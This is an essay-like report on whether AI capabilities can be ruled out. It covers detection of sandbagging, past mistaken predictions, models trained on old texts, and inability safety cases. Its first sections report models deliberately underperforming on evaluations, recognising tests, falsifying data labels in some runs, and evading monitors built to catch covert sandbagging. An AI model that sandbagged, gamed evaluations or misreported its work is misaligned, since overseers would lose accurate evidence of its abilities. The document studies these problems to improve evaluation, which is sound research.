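Harding and Sharadin's definition of trying makes it possible to describe sandbagging without assuming that models have intentions. A sandbagged answer is best explained as directed at a low score, whereas a plain error is directed at the right answer but misses it. A model that refuses does so openly, so the evaluator knows to discard the result.

Developers can also train a model to appear weak, as researchers do with password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* calls this "developer-induced" sandbagging and distinguishes it from "model-initiated" sandbagging, which comes from objectives or behaviour that the model has learned. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* adds that developers might cause a model to score below its ability by mistake. A shallow attempt to remove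 a dangerous skill could leave the skill in place but unused, and training a model not to refuse could replace open refusals with quietly bad answers.

An evaluator who sees only a wrong answer often can't tell whether the system lacked the ability or hid it. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is underperformance relative to an ability that may be unknown. In its experiments, an answer counts as sandbagging only if it is wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript, judges the mistake deliberate. This test works only when the transcript contains signs of a decision to underperform.

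### What models have done without instructions

Models have strategically underperformed in tests that gave them a motive to do so. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities that served a long-term goal. The goals researchers put in its standing instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. In earlier experiments by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, models also underperformed without being explicitly asked to. These results don't show how often models underperform in ordinary tests, where they aren't threatened with losing capabilities.

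The evidence about newer models is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes two outside tests of whether Astra would deliberately do assigned work badly. The UK AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging simulated AI safety research unprompted. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of another simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither test measured whether Astra would deliberately underperform on a capability evaluation.

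When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model did so, and monitors designed to detect this did not catch it. The AI news publication Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if the model tried to sandbag (deliberately underperform) covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". So there is good evidence that Astra can sandbag, but little evidence that it does so without being told to. The lack of observed cases is only mildly reassuring if OpenAI would probably have missed them.

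### Five models and a team of detectives

In December 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which tested whether evaluators could catch underperforming models. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to perform like a weaker model on some tests. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were not trained to underperform, though two had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

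A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science, computer security and tic-tac-toe. This team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model underperforming.

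| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged two or three correct. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably overstated its probabilities, but it still suspected the wrong models.

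Judging the models by their outside behaviour worked worst. In an easier practice game, the team had caught one model whose mistakes were obviously intentional. But Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model, and the team declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". An automated reader found Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Yew was a copy of a small honest model that the team already had for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected a model of that size to do better and mistook its ordinary failures for deception. Trying different prompts also helped little, because honest models often improved as much as the deliberately underperforming ones, sometimes after prompts that seemed irrelevant.

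Looking at model internals was more promising. The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish honest from dishonest role-play. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores across many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and didn't work on Oak. The team had no reliable way to tell a real signal from a false one, so it gave the probes little weight and missed Cedar.

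Fine-tuning models on a single correct demonstration of the relevant test worked best. It restored Cedar's full performance, which revealed that Cedar had been underperforming. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on Oak's security challenges, but after the game the researchers found that one demonstration raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been underperforming by only about 13 points, so the training had also improved it beyond its original level.

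Honest models improved too, which caused false alarms. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science test, so the team went on suspecting it. Most models rose to nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. For Oak, the training also had to match the test. Oak underperformed on only one kind of task and hardly improved on it after training on anything else, whereas a demonstration of one task unlocked Cedar's ability on several others.

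The researchers conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removal is usually enough for measuring capability, because an evaluator who trains every model on the test and records the higher score doesn't need to know whether deception, a bad prompt or bad luck made the first score low. The cause does matter to someone deciding whether a model can be trusted. With only ten models, counting the practice game, and one detecting team, the study is too small to establish a general success rate for either removal or detection.

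### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. One of their methods is to ask multiple-choice questions. Somebody who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as someone guessing. A score well below that suggests the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The table shows how often a guesser would score far below 25.

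| Score | Chance that a guesser scores this or lower |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 15 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000 |

A score of 20 is unremarkable, but a score of 10 is strong evidence that the answers weren't guesses. A score of 25 doesn't show ignorance, because a person who knows every answer could ignore the questions and guess. Even a score of 10 has an innocent explanation if the answers follow a pattern. Someone who always chooses the first option will score 10 if the examiner happened to put only ten correct answers there.

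In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small language models. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi largely did not follow the instruction. Llama-3-8B did worse than before, but mostly because it tended to choose options in the middle of the list. On physics questions whose correct answer was in the position it chose most often, its accuracy rose by about 33 percentage points.

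Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, and Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4%. The models therefore had the knowledge the test was designed to measure, but a general instruction to do badly didn't lead them to use it to avoid right answers.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli shuffled the answer options to test whether Llama was choosing by position when prompted to underperform. Llama chose the fifth option on 51% of questions before the shuffle and 50% after it, although the content in that position had changed. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was fifth and 4% when it was first, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. The result was less clear on individual questions, because Llama picked the same position both times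 in only 37% of cases, below the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a fixed rule. An unusual preference for certain positions might therefore help to reveal underperformance, but Cacioli found it in only one small model and doesn't know how often honest models would show it under other unusual prompts.

### Recovering an ability from inside the model

Larger models can show the below-chance pattern. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, researchers gave models an incentive to answer incorrectly. Llama-3.3-70B then scored 14.5% on WMDP, the four-option test of weapons-related knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, so a psychologist's test would have caught the underperformance. This instruction was closer to Cacioli's request for the least likely answer than to a general request to do badly, so model size alone may not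 explain the difference between the studies.

The researchers mainly wanted to know what changes inside a model when it underperforms. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information between tokens, in four models with 20 to 70 billion weights. They used four methods to group heads that tended to be active together during honest answers. In all 16 combinations of model and method, the heads within a group were less coordinated when the model underperformed.

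They then switched off the few heads whose coordination had fallen most. In all 16 combinations, this recovered more of the hidden ability on average than switching off the same number of random heads. Honest accuracy never fell by more than 1.25 points. When they instead trained small adjustments to those heads on correct answers, Llama's WMDP score rose from 14.5% to 62.9%.

The study also found that ordinary fine-tuning can recover less of a hidden ability than other methods. It restored one password-locked Mistral model to only about 18% accuracy, while adjusting the selected heads brought the model to 52% and putting five worked examples in the prompt brought it to 51%. In the auditing game, by contrast, prompts had failed and a single training demonstration had worked. An evaluator who tries only one method could therefore miss an ability that another would recover easily.

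The method also requires comparing honest answers with underperforming ones. The researchers could produce both by giving different instructions, but when a model underperforms for unknown reasons, an evaluator may not know which of its answers are honest.

### Models that recognise tests

To underperform only on tests, a model has to distinguish them from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

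These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not what they notice unprompted. Recognition is also a capability, so a model could in principle underperform on this test too. Li and colleagues call this an open problem.

GPT-6 Astra often says, without being asked, that it may be in a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in the chain of thought in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. The same caution would apply to a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

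A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That decision was reasonable, since the quality of the evidence was unknown, but it left open whether recognising the evaluation had changed the model's behaviour.

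A model may have noticed that it is being graded or monitored even if its chain of thought doesn't mention it. OpenAI points out that reasoning about graders and monitors may stop appearing in the chain of thought as training continues. Astra can also do more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue them in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases. Another model, asked to pick the real record from a pair in which one was simulated, chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour, but evaluators could use the same approach to measure ability by placing difficult tasks within ordinary work.

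### Could any test count?

When models can hide their abilities, their successes on tests still count as evidence. Hiding an ability lowers a score, so a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, even if it hid that ability on other occasions.

When a model fails a test, other kinds of evidence can help, though the sceptic is right that more of the same test won't. Suppose an evaluator starts with the 47% probability from the earlier example that the model has the ability, and then trains it on correct demonstrations. If this training recovers a hidden ability 95% of the time and the model still fails, the probability falls to about 4%. As before, the 95% has to come from experiments with models that hide an ability in a similar way.

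If a model learns slowly during longer training, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did, that also suggests it lacks the knowledge rather than withholding it.

The evaluator can also look for evidence against sandbagging. To sandbag, a model has to recognise the test, tend to underperform on it, and do so consistently enough that it never succeeds by accident. If it fails just as badly on the same task in realistic work, where it shows no sign of recognising a test, sandbagging becomes a less likely explanation. Internal probes can add to this evidence if they have already worked on similar models, although a probe that detects nothing is weak evidence on its own.

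The claim that a model hides its ability from every one of these methods is axiomatic rejection in reverse, since no failure could count against it. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator might have a hidden ability to write sonnets. Someone who suspects hiding should be able to name a result that would change their mind, such as continued failure after training that has recovered the same skill in other models.

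The sceptic's case is stronger for tasks that nobody knows how to demonstrate. An evaluator can write out a correct answer to a science question and train a model on it, but may have no example of a successful attack on a well-defended network or of a research breakthrough. Trial-and-error training could replace demonstrations only if the model sometimes succeeds and the evaluator can recognise when it does. Evaluators therefore have fewer ways to tell whether a model that fails at such a task lacks the ability or is hiding it.

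## How past exclusions have fared

Some claims that an AI system would never do something were specific enough to check. In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that if you push a table, an object on it moves with it. He reasoned that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to need explaining. By 2023, GPT-4 answered questions like this easily.

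LeCun based his claim on a gap in the training data that was probably smaller than he thought. People write stories that obey rules they never state. When a character wheels a trolley of dishes into a dining room, the dishes arrive too, and training on many such stories rewards a model for predicting this. LeCun's example was well known by 2023, so GPT-4 might have memorised the answer. Changing the objects and the direction of the push tests for memorisation, and current models still answer correctly after such changes.

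In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a bet with a reader about image generators, which often muddled the parts of a description. If a user asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak, the generator might put the key in the wrong place. Alexander expected larger models to fix this, and his opponent doubted it. They agreed on five descriptions and a deadline of June 2025. Alexander declared victory after three months, but readers disputed whether the pictures matched the descriptions, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 a newer generator from OpenAI won him the bet.

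de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, revises a milder exclusion of his own. In 2025 he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which he still thinks was probably true. He had suspected that models were the wrong tool for the job, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He gave up that explanation once models had solved important open problems in mathematics. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. His report of what models did in 2025 may have been accurate, but his reason for expecting the weakness to last was wrong.

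### New mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new idea. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make such progress, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

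An OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate.

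Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on the code and confirmed that every step was valid. A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, so experts also had to compare the theorem in the code with the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the code as a proof of the classical conjecture.

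By his own account, summarised by MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge guided Claude's work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore refutes the claim that language models can contribute nothing new to mathematics, but someone could still claim that they need a mathematician to guide them. A second result, from 2 December, weakens that claim. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, and the company's researchers then confirmed the argument.

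Some narrower exclusions are consistent with these results. Collins had already classed mathematics as a closed domain in which machines could make discoveries, and Zahavy's argument is about new axioms, not proofs. An earlier success came in May 2026, when a model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the refutation real conceptual progress, because the model introduced some small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force. But Mullainathan adds that the model combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, whereas Einstein drew his from places that seemed unrelated.

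### How large the general error has been

Forecasts on many questions are a better guide to how wrong people usually are than a few striking cases. Todd looked at such forecasts and found that almost everybody had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

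| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
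| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both test scores, but his forecasts were still far too low. He attributes part of the error to how he read the scores. On the trend models were following, a rise from 2% to 4% was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same number of extra points each year will underestimate scores by a growing margin.

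Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of computer security, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Underestimating this ability is a problem for anyone who wants to exclude dangerous abilities in advance.

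Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, with what had happened. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The underestimates mostly concerned how well models would do on tests, especially in mathematics.

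### Does the record discredit exclusion?

A list of refuted exclusions is a biased sample. If someone says, without a deadline, that a system will never do something, one success refutes the claim, but no number of failures confirms it. The list can therefore only grow, even if most exclusions are true. Alexander's bet was a fairer test because his opponent would have won if no generator had succeeded by June 2025. People also tend to remember the embarrassing mistakes and overlook the many dull exclusions that turned out to be right, such as the judgement that GPT-2 could not do a lawyer's job.

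Some of the refuted claims were also about older designs. A critic in 2020 who doubted that a text predictor could do research mathematics was thinking of a model that answered immediately, without tools. Claude could reason at length before answering, and in the Riemann case it worked with a mathematician and a proof checker. Claude's success shows that the critic was wrong to generalise to all later systems, though possibly right about the models of 2020.

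One limit that has partly persisted is that leading models still guess when they don't know a fact, although how often they do so varies widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in autumn 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so on only 4%. A prediction in 2022 that language models would go on inventing facts would have been right about many of them, but the stronger claim that no language model could learn to admit ignorance would have been wrong, or nearly so. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is consistent with both figures because it applies only to systems that meet its calibration condition.

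None of the refuted claims rested on a theorem. LeCun, Alexander's opponent and de Neufville each started from a task that models did badly, or seemed bound to do badly, and gave a plausible reason why this would continue. They had not shown that the missing ingredient was necessary or that later systems would also lack it. The record seems to be evidence against this careless use of exclusion. It doesn't weaken a proof about a fixed-depth transformer, and it gives little reason to doubt a modest claim that a particular model can't do a task this year.

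### Models that have read only old texts

Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump to new axioms, a claim that a test could in principle settle. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity.

The training has to start from scratch because a modern model already knows the answer, and disguising the question may not help. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion weights had to say which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation of the old one. The pairs came from three episodes in the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when the researchers replaced them; guessing would give 50%. The exception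 was relativity, which the model got right every time even with the names replaced, because it could recognise the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2) from the algebra.

In a strict version of Hassabis's test, developers would submit their system's design before a committee of experts chose the historical breakthrough, so that nobody could prepare for it. The committee would assemble everything known before the discovery and nothing from after it. It would give the system the problems that scientists faced at the time, without pointing out the clues that later proved important. A team would supply the result of any experiment the system proposed, if that experiment was possible at the time. The system would pass if its theory was formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

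A test of Zahavy's claim would also have to use only texts from before 1907, when Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle. Einstein had published on it by 1911, so a complete collection of texts up to that year would include the jump that Zahavy thinks a model can't make. Zahavy already grants that a model might manage the rest, so a success with a 1911 cutoff would not refute him.

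Researchers have so far tried only much simpler versions. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. As 张 reports, Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and often just imitated the style of old physics texts.

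*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers tried to filter out later material, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president in the 1930s. Talkie can't be used to test whether a model would discover relativity or quantum mechanics, because physicists had published both before 1931. It could only be used to test for later ideas, such as those in Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

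Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how capable such models are and how much later knowledge has leaked into them, including Hla's pre-1900 model, GPT-1900, and their own TypewriterLM. The science test in the table uses the harder questions from a school-level multiple-choice set, on which guessing scores about 25%. The last two columns show how often a version trained to follow instructions could give correct information about a historical event.

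| Model | Weights | Science test | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Given these scores, Hla's negative result is weak evidence. A model that does no better than chance at school science would almost certainly fail to discover relativity, whether or not language models in general can form new hypotheses. GPT-2, which learned from modern web pages, scored 28.2% on the same test, and nobody would expect it to derive relativity either. If a test would reveal an ability only 1% of the time, then by the formula for failed tests, a failure lowers the probability that the ability exists from 50% to just 49.7%.

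Part of the weakness comes from the data. Old books exist only on paper, and software makes many mistakes when it converts scans into text. Levine and colleagues found that training on this text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, rising to about 70% after some automatic cleaning. Levine's and Luo's teams also used mainly English texts, while Planck and Einstein published their most important papers in German. The tests may also be slightly unfair to models trained on old text. When Luo's team rewrote a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, and a modern model's fell from 66% to 54%.

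To interpret a failure by a model trained only on old texts, researchers need a comparison model of the same size and design trained on modern ones. Levine's team built one for Talkie. If the comparison model can't work with relativity even after being trained on texts about it, the old-text model's failure is no evidence about whether it lacked the imagination to invent the theory.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because a few leaked pages about relativity would be enough for a model to repeat the central idea. Even the small leaks in the table could therefore matter, including the 0.9%, which is about nine events out of 1,025. Luo and colleagues traced leaks in their model to journals that libraries had catalogued by the year the series began. One such series had let in text about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

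Later knowledge can also reach a model after its main training. Hla trained GPT-1900 to follow instructions using answers written by modern models, and Talkie's developers used Claude models to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it. The test question can also give away later knowledge. If it describes Einstein's elevator, it gives the model one of his main insights, so even a good answer would not show that the model could have thought of the elevator itself.

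Suppose a model able to make the leap would pass such a test 60% of the time, and a model unable to make it would still pass 30% of the time because of leaks. A pass would then raise the probability that a model can make the leap from 50% to only 67%. If leaks let a model without the ability pass only 1% of the time, a pass would raise that probability to 98%. Cleaner data would make a pass much more informative, but it would not solve the problem of weak models. Levine's team estimates that it could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

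Easier tasks already give some information. Talkie's developers showed their models a few examples of programs in Python, a language invented decades after the cutoff, and asked for new ones. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. For example, when shown a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a very modest success, but a leaked page about the United Nations is unlikely to explain it.

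### Making a model forget

Another approach is to train a modern model to forget one discovery. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 well-known algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion weights. They then gave each model a programming problem that required the forgotten algorithm, and let it run code and learn from its mistakes.

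Two of the models reinvented Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, in 56% and 88% of attempts. But without a hint, all three models failed to find the same nine of the 20 algorithms in 128 attempts per algorithm. With step-by-step hints, two models found all 20 at least once, so they had not simply lost the ability to program.

The experiment has the same two weaknesses as the historical ones. The models may not have forgotten everything, so some successes could be partly memory. Zhao's team therefore treats the success rates as a rough upper bound. The failures come from small models and don't show what a model many times larger would do. The team also found that success rates fell by 19–39% when it only stopped models from writing an algorithm's name, without making them forget anything. This suggests that the models relied heavily on recall, although forbidding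 certain words might also disrupt a model's reasoning.

### Invented laws of physics

Researchers can avoid leaked answers by inventing laws that no textbook contains. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave models 10 to 12 observations of an imaginary world in everyday language. Each model had to propose rules that explained the observations, restate them precisely, and use them to predict new cases. It passed only if it got every stage right. In two of the worlds, its rules also had to be concise and well organised.

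In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops when the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises by nature. In the third, "Decay World", every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. Each model had five attempts per world.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
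|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The totals combine several kinds of failure. In the first world, Gemini fell back on ordinary physics in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time, but failed three times because its list of rules was badly organised. If organisation didn't count, nine of the 15 attempts would have passed. The models also had to avoid a list of modern terms, and in the second world Claude lost marks for describing objects as "denser". Newtonian ideas may have influenced its answer, but the word could also be a slip of vocabulary.

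Decay World shows most clearly how familiar physics gets in the way. One observation describes a weight on a spring that swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, which fits the rule:

10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7

A physicist might assume instead that the energy falls by 1% per second. Energy depends on the square of the swing, so the swing would shrink only half as fast:

10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1

The models often made this type of mistake when they predicted new cases. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. If each prediction independently has a 62% chance of being right, a model will get all four predictions in an attempt right only about 15% of the time. The models could therefore pass none of the 15 attempts and still get many individual predictions right.

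The models had a more serious weakness at the first stage. Eight of the 15 attempts in Decay World failed to produce adequate rules, most often because the model missed that a single rate governed the cooling cup, the slowing top, the spring and the orbit. Unifying different phenomena is closer to what Newton and Einstein did than calculating a prediction is. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained an error, the model also reviewed its work and reported no errors.

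The passes count against the claim that models can only recite physics they have read, at least in the F = mv world, where they had to work out the rule from observations. They don't show that a model could make Einstein's jump, because Zhang had already chosen which observations needed explaining. The failures are also weak evidence, because five in a row still leave a 95% upper limit of about 45% on a model's success rate. The models Zhang tested also belong to the generation that scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which later models largely mastered within months.

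Future systems may pass such tests and still not produce a new theory of the real world. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that this would also be informative, because the obstacle might then lie partly in physics. The remaining theories may be too complex, or impossible to test with any experiment people can carry out. Human physicists would then be stuck too, and a model's failure to find the next general relativity would not show that it lacked Einstein's ability.

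## Ruling out dangerous capabilities in practice

Safety evaluators put the burden of proof on whoever says that a dangerous capability is absent. Unless the developer can show that it is absent, evaluators treat the capability as present, even if no test has revealed it. They do this because people may die if a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't help someone make a weapon, whereas wrongly concluding that a model could never discover relativity does little harm.

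A rough comparison of costs explains the rule. Let p be the probability that a model has the capability and that, without safeguards, somebody uses it to cause a harm of size H. Let K be the cost of safeguards that would prevent the harm. The safeguards are worth having when:

p × H > K, or p > K / H

If the safeguards cost $10 million and the harm would cost $10 billion, the developer should add them whenever p is above 0.1%, so even a developer who is 99% sure that no such harm would follow should add them. For a harmless skill such as writing sonnets, H is close to zero, so nobody needs to prove that a model lacks it.

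### The inability argument

An inability argument is a documented case that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. It is one type of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases date from 1965, when Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out how AI developers could make one. For inability, the work has six steps:

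1. Define the harm. "Dangerous" is too vague to test, so the developer specifies outcomes, such as terrorists using the model to develop a biological weapon.
2. Break the harm into the abilities it requires. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways to bring about the outcome and what each would take.
3. Choose stand-in tasks. It would be dangerous to test whether a model can really help build a weapon, so evaluators use safer and easier tasks that any system able to cause the harm should manage.
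4. Elicit strongly. The model has to fail the stand-in tasks even after evaluators have fine-tuned it on human demonstrations of them.
5. Add a margin. Users may find better scaffolds than the red team did, so the model should fail by a wide gap, ideally on easier versions of the tasks too.
6. Set an expiry date. The case covers a fixed period of use, and the developer has to reassess the model before extending it.

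Like Searle and Zahavy, the developer argues that the system lacks something necessary, in this case an ability needed to cause a harm. The developer relies on evaluators' tests to show this, rather than inferring it from what the system is. The premise that the harm requires the ability still comes from reasoning in advance. In one of Clymer's examples, the harm is an AI system making money and copying itself across the internet, and the stand-in task is opening an account on a website for paid piecework. A model that can't open the account might still make money another way.

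Clymer and colleagues consider the argument strong when the margin is large, as it was for GPT-2. But they expect it to stop working, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Its developer would then have to argue that safeguards contain it or that it reliably behaves well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same prediction.

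### A worked example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the argument to hacking and separate conventional attacks from entirely new kinds. Nobody can list the new kinds beforehand, so the developer promises to monitor how people use the model and to take it offline quickly if necessary. For conventional attacks, the developer combines types of attacker, method and target, and starts with the combinations that demand the least skill. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

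In the example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The stand-in tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. In these challenges, the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters.

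To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how people do on the same challenges. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the first set and apprentices solve 40%. The developer sets the limit at 30% to leave a margin. Non-experts who use the model then solve 18%, and the model working alone, with fine-tuning and a good scaffold, solves 22%. Both scores are below the limit, so this part of the argument seems to hold.

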